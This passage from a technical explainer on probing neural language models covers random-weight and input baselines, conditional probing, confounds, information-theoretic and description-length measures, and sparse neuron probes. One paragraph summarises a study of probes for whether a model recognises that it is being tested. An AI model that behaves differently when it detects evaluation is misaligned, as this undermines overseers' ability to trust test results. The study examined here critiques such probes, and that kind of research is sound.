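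When the probe is trained on all the data, training the network seems to add only 3 points to part-of-speech tagging accuracy. With 1% of the data it adds 20, and the untrained network does worse than a most-frequent-tag baseline. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the gap shrinks because a probe with plenty of data can memorise which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. They checked this by training probes to identify a nearby word from a single activation vector. The untrained LSTMs beat every trained one at this, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging can't come from a better record of the neighbouring words.

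The amount of data can change which network scores higher. An autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input, scored 93.1% on parts of speech with all the data, slightly below the untrained network. With 1% of the data, its first layer scored 82.3%, while the untrained network scored 74.5%. The comparison is therefore worth running with several training set sizes.

Untrained networks can also help check whether a trend across layers comes from training. Earlier work found that probes predict part-of-speech tags more accurately from the first layer of translation models than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained LSTMs, with 93.7% accuracy for the first layer and 90.5% for the second, so the architecture alone can produce this trend.

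### What a gain over random weights leaves open

A probe that does better on a trained network than on an untrained one is evidence that training made the property easier to read. Beating random guessing doesn't show this, because a probe can do so using information that was already in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this argument and recommends comparing a network with many randomised copies, because a single copy may be unusual. Its experiment on spatial information used 100 copies that kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and randomised everything in the layers above. Probes on the last layer of these copies still explained about 38% of the variance, though the pretrained model did better by about 25 standard deviations.

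That figure measures how consistent the advantage is, and a small advantage can be very consistent if the random copies all score alike. The random layers had also made the spatial information harder to read than it was in the embeddings, so a network that copied its embeddings unchanged to the last layer would have beaten the baseline without computing anything about space. Showing that the trained layers compute something also requires comparing them with their input.

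The baseline has to match the original experiment in everything except the source of the weights. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which tests for information about who did what to whom, freezes the layers but retrains the token embeddings during probing, so its random baseline retrains them too. Otherwise, the trained model's gain over the baseline would include whatever the new embeddings had learned from the labelled data.

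Networks with random weights still score above chance on recent architectures. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the individual dimensions of three language models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. The average score was 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 with trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison used only one random copy of each model, so it doesn't show how much the random-weight scores vary between copies.

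### Baselines built from the input

The simplest baselines don't use the network. A bag-of-words classifier uses how often each word occurs in a text but ignores word order. A common version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires probes in one of its experiments to beat TF-IDF by at least 10 points. Another option is to run the probe on the token embeddings, which encode the word but nothing about the sentence around it.

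Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, committed to both checks before they ran their experiments. They sampled ten answers to each question from Qwen2.5 models and trained linear probes to predict whether the answers would disagree unusually often. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered. Five models and six sets of questions gave 30 combinations. A combination counted only if a probe at some depth reached an AUROC of 0.65, beat 20 sets of shuffled labels, and beat a TF-IDF classifier that saw only the prompt. The probe on the token embedding also had to score between 0.4 and 0.6. The last token's embedding carries no information about the particular question, so a higher score would point to a mistake in the set-up. Ghosh and colleagues dropped one combination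 because its embedding probe scored 0.634.

They then ran a follow-up, designed after seeing the first results, that tested probes at 21 depths to find where they first become informative. On average, this was about 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and about 28% for mathematical reasoning. At that depth for factual questions, the probe scored below TF-IDF in 9 of the 11 combinations. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, the probe scored 0.864 at layer 1 on questions about popular subjects, and TF-IDF scored 0.882. The wording of the question was enough to predict the disagreement, so the early depth is weak evidence that the models assess their factual knowledge almost at once. The probe reached 0.941 at its best layer, so later layers may well add information, although this is the best of 21 scores and TF-IDF was scored only once.

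On grade-school arithmetic, by contrast, TF-IDF scored 0.495 for the 7-billion-parameter base model, while the probe scored 0.708 where it first became informative. A baseline can therefore explain one result in a study but not another.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score can be misleading when the baseline and the layer contain different information. In the earlier example, 10% of tokens have an unusual tag for their word, so a probe on the token embedding gets 90% right. Suppose a layer records the tags of those unusual tokens and nothing else. A probe on the layer gets that 10% right and guesses the rest. If one guess in ten is correct, it scores 10 + 9 = 19%. Subtracting the embedding's score gives −71 points, even though the layer contains all the tag information missing from the embedding.

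Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the probe both. Let B be the baseline vector, φ(X) the layer's activation vector, and Perf the probe's performance on held-out data. The usual comparison is

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B),

and theirs is

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where the square brackets join two vectors end to end and 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the two inputs the same length. In the example, a linear probe can add up a score of 1 for the word's usual tag, from B, and a score of 2 for any tag that the layer records. The larger score wins, so the probe gets everything right, and the result is 100 − 90 = 10 points. This is what the layer adds.

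If performance is the negative cross-entropy, the result has an interpretation in terms of information. Let V be the family of probes that the researcher allows, such as all linear ones. The V-entropy H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average value of −log f[r](y) that any probe f in the family can reach when it predicts the property Y from the representation R. Conditional probing then estimates

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X)).

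Restricting probes to the family V matters because layers can't add information about the input, only make it easier to use. If V included every possible probe, no layer could allow better predictions than the original sentence.

Hewitt and colleagues used this to return to ELMo, where selectivity had suggested that layer 1's lead over layer 2 might come from how easily a probe can recognise words there. With the token embeddings as the baseline, linear probes gave these results in bits:

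| Property | Difference: layer 1 | Difference: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 1's lead on parts of speech shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or 0.01, so much of it came from information already in the embeddings. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model from 2019, the usual comparison shows part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already in the embeddings fades, while the rest survives much deeper. Conditioning made no difference for named entities and sentiment.

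A positive result from a conditional probe doesn't show that the network learned anything. A random LSTM also adds information to a word's embedding, because it mixes in neighbouring words. When trained on all the data, a probe on Zhang and Bowman's untrained network beat the baseline of predicting the most frequent tag by almost 4 points. Running the conditional probe on an untrained network as well would separate the contribution of training from that of the architecture.

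### When the labels go along with something else

The problems discussed so far arise when the probe or the input supplies the answer. A very simple probe can also detect a property that the network does encode but that is not the one in the label.

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for truth and collects 200 statements, half of them true. The false ones tend to be longer:

| | 6 words | 9 words |
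|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 20 |
| False | 20 | 80 |

Suppose a layer records the number of words in a statement and nothing about its truth. A linear probe learns to label statements shorter than 7.5 words as true, and it gets 80% right on new statements from the same source. The probe needs only one weight and one constant, so excess capacity doesn't explain its accuracy. With shuffled labels, its accuracy falls to 50%. An untrained network may encode length less exactly. If a probe on that network gets 70% right, the trained network's 10-point gain comes from encoding length better. Even a TF-IDF baseline may not reveal the problem, because TF-IDF usually rescales each text's word counts to the same total size, and true and false statements may use much the same words.

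A baseline classifier given only the number of words also gets 80%. Adding the activation vector doesn't improve its accuracy, so the conditional result is 80 − 80 = 0. A test set with matched lengths also shows that the probe tracks length rather than truth. With 20 statements in each of the four combinations of length and truth, the probe labels every short statement true and every long one false, so it is right half the time.

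An input baseline can expose a confound only if its features capture that confound. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes for whether a language model recognises that someone is testing it. The usual method takes the average activation vector for prompts that announce a test, subtracts the average for prompts that suggest ordinary use, and checks how well the resulting direction separates 400 other texts. Length alone separates these texts with an AUROC of only 0.595, which suggests little confounding, but counts of individual words separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. The "test" texts are multiple-choice questions, full of words like "choice", and the others are requests from real users.

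The word-count classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the 400 texts and the probe was not. In a fairer comparison, Noël kept the original pairs of prompts but randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which made the resulting direction meaningless. Such directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Even a meaningless direction can score well because the score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers. It can't be negative, and the direction gets many chances to line up with some difference in format.

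Noël also varied the wording of the prompts, pairing six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use while keeping the task text the same. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 across the 36 combinations, and was positive for 21 and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but two other model families also gave both signs. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Because the ranking of the models changed with the wording, averaging over more wordings would help, but adding more test texts would hardly help.

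Researchers can try to subtract a known confound. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) does this for probes that look for benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Such a probe learns to separate suspect questions from questions the model can't have seen. If the two sets come from different dates, they differ in topic and style, and a classifier with no access to the model can often tell them apart. Braun therefore requires the sets to be exchangeable, meaning that without contamination, nobody could tell which set a question came from better than chance by reading it. The probe also has to read activations from before the answer, because later activations could reflect the probability the model assigns to the answer, which contamination directly affects.

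The protocol measures how the probe's accuracy changes with depth and subtracts an estimate of the change that surface differences alone would cause. On real models this estimate was large, spanning up to 29.1 points between layers when the sets came from different dates. It was also unstable. In four tests on deliberately contaminated models, its standard deviation across different splits of the data was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution (the results expected without contamination). Allowing for this instability raised the p-value of the one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun reports no contamination in any of the tests, even for the models known to be contaminated, which suggests that the method has little power at these levels of contamination. More generally, a baseline score is an estimate, and its error carries over to any gain measured against it.

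Some confounds come from the model rather than the input text. A probe for whether an answer is correct may instead detect the probability the model assigns to it, since models usually assign more probability to correct answers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, separated the two by choosing training pairs in which the correct answer was the more probable one in one condition and the less probable one in the other. The labels marked correctness in both conditions, and the test questions were the same.

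Yu and colleagues compared the probes with a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. In all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, the first kind of probe chose the correct answer more often than this baseline, and the second kind chose it less often. Another probe was trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model preferred. It still picked the correct answer on 78.0% of four-choice science questions for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50.0% for the baseline.

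The effect was smaller when a model wrote out its reasoning on arithmetic problems, with accuracies of 78.7% and 70.7% on 188 questions, a difference of 15 questions. Yu and colleagues' results show that correctness probes can depend heavily on the model's preferences, but not that they depend on preferences alone. Revealing this confound required training data in which preference and correctness disagree. Comparisons with word counts or an untrained network would not have revealed it, because the preferences exist only in the trained model.

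### Minimal pairs and new templates

It is often easier to remove confounds from the data than to subtract them later. A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ only in what the property requires, such as "these dogs like to jump" and "these dogs likes to jump". Topic, length and most of the words are the same. The remaining difference can still give the answer away, since a probe could simply learn that "likes" is wrong. Crossing the pairs prevents this:

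| Sentence | Grammatical |
|---|---|
| The dog likes to jump | Yes |
| The dogs like to jump | Yes |
| The dog like to jump | No |
| The dogs likes to jump | No |

Each word now occurs equally often in both classes, and only the combination of words determines the class. This is the pattern from the binding problem, so no weighted sum of word counts can classify all four sentences correctly.

Pairs from a single template (a fixed sentence with slots to fill) may still share quirks that a probe can use. Testing the probe on templates not used in training addresses this. For example, in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) built stories about blame and responsibility from 11 templates covering eight scenario types. They trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth.

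Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, combined minimal pairs with transfer in 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe has almost no capacity. It subtracts the average vector of the ungrammatical sentences from that of the grammatical ones, then classifies a new sentence by the sign of its vector's dot product with the difference. They counted a probe as successful if it outperformed probes with shuffled labels both significantly and by at least 5 points.

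In 40 of the datasets, annotations mark the word at which a sentence becomes ungrammatical. Just before that word, the two sentences in a pair may already differ, but both could still end grammatically, so a probe for grammaticality should fail there. It did in every model, while probes at the marked word and at the end of the sentence worked. This control is more demanding than shuffling the labels because it keeps the real labels and any differences in wording before the error.

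Li and Kim then trained a probe on each of the 40 datasets and tested it on all the others. Probes that had learned the quirks of particular constructions should have failed on new ones. Leaving out the tests within the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by only about 4 points at the marked word and 2 points at the end of the sentence. Accuracy depended more on the phenomenon. It was 14 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena at the marked word, and almost 7 points higher at the end of the sentence.

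They also gave the probes training data designed to mislead them, much as in the study of correctness probes. They chose the grammatical sentences to which the model gave the lowest probability and the ungrammatical ones to which it gave the highest. A probe that relied on probability should have performed far worse, but the largest drop in any model was 3.2 points.

The signal is broad but weak. Even in the five strongest models, successful English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal also isn't purely grammatical, since probes for grammaticality succeeded in 11.2% of tests on other properties, such as plausibility and truth, compared with 55.9% of tests on grammar. Removing the directions for these properties from the probes barely affected their performance on grammar, except in the smallest models.

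## Measuring how easily the information can be extracted

Controls for memorisation and confounds do not settle how powerful a probe should be. Researchers have usually preferred simple probes because they have little capacity to learn the task themselves. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued instead for using whichever probe predicts best, however complex it is.

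### The case for the strongest probe

If probing is meant to find out how much a layer's activation vectors R reveal about a label Y, the natural quantity is the mutual information,

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which measures uncertainty in bits. H(Y | R) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows R and uses it perfectly. If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, H(Y) is 1 bit, and if R determines which it is, the mutual information is also 1 bit.

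Nobody can calculate H(Y | R) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities p. A probe supplies estimates q, and its expected cross-entropy is

H(Y | R) + KL(p‖q).

The KL divergence measures how far the estimates are from the true probabilities and is never negative. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

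Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to predict part-of-speech tags in eleven languages from the vectors of multilingual BERT, a 2018 language model. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs and kept the best. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the probe's cross-entropy was 0.23 bits, so the vectors carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. With fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, the cross-entropy was 0.39 bits. BERT's advantage was only 0.16 bits in English, and it had none in six of the eleven languages. In Basque, the cross-entropy was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. If a BERT vector identifies its word, it can't carry less information about the tag than a fastText vector, so the shortfall must come from the probes.

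### Why no layer can add information

Let X be the input text. The network computes R from X, and the information that X and R together carry about Y can be split in two ways:

I(Y; X) + I(Y; R | X) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; X | R).

The second term on the left is zero, because anyone who has the text can compute R and learns nothing new from seeing it. Rearranging gives

I(Y; R) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | R) ≤ I(Y; X),

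since information can't be negative. This is the data-processing inequality. If no two texts produce the same R, then R also determines X. The subtracted term is then zero, and the layer carries exactly as much information about Y as the text does.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that every activation vector is unique. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved something close to this for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for large language models. Two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token, both when the weights are random and after any finite number of training steps. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. The proof does not cover quantization, which rounds numbers to a few bits and can make different vectors identical. In these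 models, the vector at a given word depends only on the text so far, so it contains no information about the words that follow beyond what that text implies.

A trained network, an untrained network and the raw text therefore all carry the same information about any label. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their definition of information, searching for syntax in a layer makes no sense because the answer is known in advance. A perfect probe would teach us only about language, not about the network. They conclude that researchers should study how easily the information can be extracted, and they call for a formal definition of ease.

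Nikolaou and colleagues' attempt to recover prompts shows that information can be present without being easy to extract. Their algorithm rebuilds a text from a layer's vectors at all positions, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the vector there. The last position's vector alone also determines the text, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the text from it to future work.

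### What a probe's loss is made of

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rewrote a probe's cross-entropy as

H(Y) − I(Y; R) + KL(p‖q).

A probe's loss can be low because the representation is informative, which makes the second term large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the third term small. Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks around this distinction. Pimentel and colleagues called it a false dichotomy, but Zhu and Rudzicz defend it.

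The data-processing argument implies that if two layers both preserve the input, the first two terms are the same for both, so any difference in loss comes from the KL term. That term depends on both the probe and the layer, because it reflects how closely a given kind of probe, with a given amount of training, can approximate the right answer from that layer's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues treat it as estimation error, but it also reflects how easily the probe can extract the information.

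Applied to control tasks, the decomposition gives a result that differs from Zhu and Rudzicz's own. Let C be the control label and KL_c the divergence on the control task. The control loss minus the real loss is

[H(C) − I(C; R) + KL_c] − [H(Y) − I(Y; R) + KL].

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that C is independent of R, so I(C; R) is zero and the difference estimates I(Y; R), up to a constant and an error of KL_c − KL. But Hewitt and Liang's control tags are fixed for each word type, so a vector that identifies the word also determines C. I(C; R) then equals H(C), and the difference is KL_c − KL − H(Y | R). When the context determines the real tag, H(Y | R) is zero, and the difference measures how much harder the random tags are to fit than the real ones. It then reflects how easily the information can be extracted rather than how much there is.

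Zhu and Rudzicz also compared two criteria for choosing a probe, selectivity and the gain over randomised vectors, across more than 10,000 probe settings. The rank correlations between the two were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe this as close agreement because the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion was just as low (0.06 to 0.18). Such weak correlations suggest that the choice of criterion often changes which probe is chosen.

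### Information that a given kind of probe can use

An intercepted message in code has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is useless to anyone who can't break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a definition that depends on the reader. For a family V of allowed predictors, the usable information is

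I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | R),

where H_V is the family's lowest average loss, as in conditional probing, and ∅ means that the predictor sees no input. If V contains every possible predictor, this is the mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions of a numerical property, it amounts to the variance that linear regression can explain.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when they differ. The pair determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no linear probe can achieve a lower expected log loss than guessing, so the usable information for linear probes is 0. If a layer adds a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both flips are 1 and 0 otherwise, the label equals x₁ + x₂ minus twice this unit. A linear probe can then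 predict the label perfectly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error of an estimate from N examples. If all log-probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error is at most

4𝓡 + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N),

where 𝓡, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise in N examples. A powerful family of probes can use more of the information, but it takes more data to measure how much.

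Training a probe is not always necessary. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) feeds each layer's vectors into the model's own output layer, a method called the logit lens, and tracks usable information from layer to layer. The predictor comes from the network itself, but this family of predictors is very narrow, so a low score at an early layer may only mean that the layer stores the information in a format the output layer can't read.

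Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, extend the idea from reading a network to training it. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, that each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, the best runs reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other. The checkpoints therefore differed greatly in a way that their accuracy before training did not show. But this training changes the network's weights, so the result describes what the network could become, not the usable information in a layer as it stands.

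### Description length

Usable information depends on the best probe in a family, not on how many examples it takes to find that probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for both. In its setup, Alice has the activation vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. Alice and Bob use the online code as follows.

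1. Alice sends the first block of t₁ labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same starting weights, on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels of two kinds and two layers, A and B:

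| Labels | Training labels | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| All | | | 230 | | 370 |

If the two probes end up equally accurate, accuracy ranks the layers as equal, but the description length is shorter for A, where the probe needed fewer examples. Voita and Titov also split the total into two parts. If a probe trained on all the data would still need 0.1 bits per label, then 100 bits of each total encode the labels, and the remaining 130 bits for A and 270 for B come from learning the probe.

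Their second method, the variational code, sends the probe explicitly. Its length is

KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | rᵢ)],

where α is a distribution over the probe's weights θ that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is a distribution fitted to the data. A weight whose exact value hardly matters has a broad β and costs few bits.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and control task. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the length of the online code in thousands of bits:

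| ELMo vectors | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: control tags | Code: real tags | Code: control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. The variational code was also longer for the random tags, at 267 compared with 163 for the real ones. It also pruned the probe during training, leaving 33 and 49 hidden units for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, layer 0 accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. Which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy even depended on the random seed, but their code lengths remained clearly different.

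This is good evidence that description length is more stable than accuracy. The gap between real and random tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. A list of random tags for 40,000 word types, at 4 bits each, takes 160,000 bits whatever the network has learned, while real tags follow rules and so take fewer bits to describe. Comparisons between layers are more informative. The code for control tags more than doubles in length from layer 0 to layer 2, which fits the earlier explanation that words become harder to recognise in higher layers. For real tags, layer 1 still has a shorter code than layer 2, which agrees with conditional probing but not with the ranking by selectivity.

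Untrained baselines remain necessary. On another part-of-speech dataset, Voita and Titov measured online code lengths of 462 thousand bits for the embeddings, 294 thousand for layer 1 with random weights and 192 thousand for the trained layer 1. Compression is the code length without a probe divided by the length with one, and the random layer improved it over the embeddings less than half as much as the trained layer did. But the random layer shortened the embeddings' code by 168 thousand bits, which is 62% of the 270 thousand by which the trained layer shortened it.

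Description length also depends on the amount of data, as Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. In their example, the label is 1 if an odd number of certain bits in a string are on. One representation is the label with random errors, and the other is the raw string. Suppose the errors affect 10% of labels and the string has 100 bits. With the noisy label, encoding each true label takes about 0.47 bits, however many examples there are. With the raw string, it takes 1 bit per example until a learner that solves equations has seen roughly 100 strings and can work out the rule, and nothing after that. The noisy label therefore gives the shorter description after 100 examples (47 bits against 100), but the raw string does after 1,000 (about 100 bits against 469).

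They propose counting only the loss above a tolerance ε that the researcher chooses. This surplus description length is

Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε),

where L(n) is the expected loss after n training examples. With ε = 0.1, layers A and B have surpluses of 130 and 270 bits, and further labels at 0.1 bits each leave both figures unchanged. The ordinary code keeps growing. With 10,000 labels, A and B would need 1,130 and 1,270 bits, and their compression would rise from 4.3 and 2.7 to 8.8 and 7.9.

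*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to measure how well models of word formation encode features of speech sounds, and reports compression to compare datasets of different sizes. But compression itself rises with dataset size, as layers A and B show, so such comparisons need equal amounts of data. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies the online code to information about gender.

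*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines description length with a control task to study Chronos, a time series model. Under its approach, a good probe should leave the control labels uncompressed. This holds for labels shuffled item by item, but labels that stay fixed for each word type can be compressed. Voita and Titov's control tags, for example, were compressed by a factor of 16.9 at layer 0.

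### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, avoid choosing a single probe. They train many, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep each probe that no other probe beats on both. These probes form the Pareto frontier. To summarise it in one number, let a(c) be the best accuracy of any probe with complexity at most c, and let C be the highest complexity allowed. The Pareto hypervolume is the area

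∫₀^C a(c) dc.

For example, take C = 1 and three probes with complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 and accuracies of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The third is more complex than the second and less accurate, so it doesn't affect the area. The area is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58.

One of their measures of complexity is the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix W. Another is the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values, which they control by adding λ‖W‖_* to the training loss. A third, which works for any kind of probe, is the probe's training accuracy on labels shuffled item by item.

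On part-of-speech tagging, a simple task, fastText and one-hot vectors, which encode only the identity of the word, surprisingly did better than BERT at every nuclear norm in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. *Pareto Probing* explains this by arguing that the simplest probes can use little beyond word identity, which is enough to get 86% of the English tags right. The set-up may have exaggerated the effect, because the one-hot vectors could change during training while BERT's stayed frozen.

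The results were different when the probes had to find the head of every word in a sentence. When complexity was measured with shuffled labels, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly lower in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). The Marathi treebank has only about 3,000 training words, which may be too few for a probe to learn to use BERT's vectors.

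### Choices that remain

Each of these measures turns the vague question of how simple a probe should be into an explicit choice that the researcher still has to make. Usable information needs a family V, the variational code needs a prior over weights, and the frontier needs a measure of complexity. The online code doesn't require encoding the probe's weights, but *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that its length depends on the learning algorithm. In Whitney and colleagues' example, a linear probe would never learn the rule from the raw string, so the code would keep using about 1 bit per label.

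A measure of a probe's complexity can unintentionally depend on the scale of the activations. If every activation in a layer is multiplied by 10, a probe with weights one tenth as large makes the same predictions. The rescaled probe has the same rank but one tenth the nuclear norm, so it counts as much simpler only when complexity is measured by nuclear norm.

Information that is easy for a probe to extract may not be easy for the network to use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes between information that activations carry and information that the model itself can exploit, and treats successful probes as a simple test of both. Strictly, a successful probe shows only that the probe can exploit the information. Later layers may be unable to perform the probe's computation, or they may be able to extract information in ways the probe cannot.

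The most principled way to choose a probe family may be to copy the part of the network that reads the layer. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) does this with a probe that has exactly the same form as an attention head, the component through which a transformer combines information from different words. The probe could extract most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, so syntax is available to the heads in these models in a form they could extract. But the probe learned its weights from labelled syntax trees, while the models' own heads learned theirs by predicting missing words. Pimentel and colleagues say it is an open question whether those heads actually use the syntax.

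## Finding which units carry the information

A probe's score does not show how many units hold the information, even when its success comes from what the network has learned. A linear probe that gives a weight to each of 4,096 units could score 95% because one unit records the property almost perfectly, or because hundreds each record a trace of it. To tell these cases apart, researchers restrict the probe to k units and plot its accuracy against k.

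The four-unit layer of apes and tools is a small example. The best probe on one or two units classifies six of the eight items correctly. A probe on any three units classifies all eight correctly if it labels an item an ape when at least two of those units are on. The accuracy curve is therefore 75% for one or two units and 100% for three or four.

### Choosing the k units

In a real layer nobody can try every set of units, since 768 units contain about 2 × 10²² sets of ten. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe several shortcuts for properties that are either present or absent:

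- Compare each unit's average activation with and without the property, and keep the k units with the largest difference.
- Keep the k units that have the most mutual information with the label.
- Train a probe on all units with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero), and keep the k units with the largest weights.
- Train a probe on many units, keep those with the largest weights, retrain on these, and repeat with ever smaller sets. Gurnee and colleagues call this adaptive thresholding.
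- For small k, use an optimisation algorithm that provably finds the best set.

They then train a new probe on the chosen units. For the last two methods, they first keep only the units with the largest mean differences, so the "best" set is only the best among those. This filter can discard useful units, because a unit can help a probe even if its average activation is the same with and without the property, as an example below shows.

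### What the curves showed in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 properties. They probed the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it detects).

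In early layers, units that detected compound words also responded to many unrelated phrases. No single unit reliably detected "social security", but the sum of three units' activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. For properties of a whole text, such as being in French or in the programming language Go, the middle layers often had a single unit that was active almost only in texts with that property. Gurnee and colleagues caution that they can't prove such a unit responds to nothing else, because they would miss a second trigger if it were rare enough.

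They also lowered k from 256 to 1 in every model. On average, larger models represented properties with fewer units, especially programming languages and facts about people. The number of units for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some properties, larger models may even use more units. A small model might have one unit for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate units for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis in online posts.

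A curve that rises slowly with k doesn't establish superposition. A probe for athletes may need several units because each one detects a different sport. The activations can distinguish this case from superposition, since only one of the units is active for each athlete, whereas superposition would activate several together. Composition is harder to rule out. For example, separate units for being alive, being female and playing football could jointly pick out living female footballers. A probe for these footballers would need all three units, and all three would be active together, as in superposition.

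### Dimension selection

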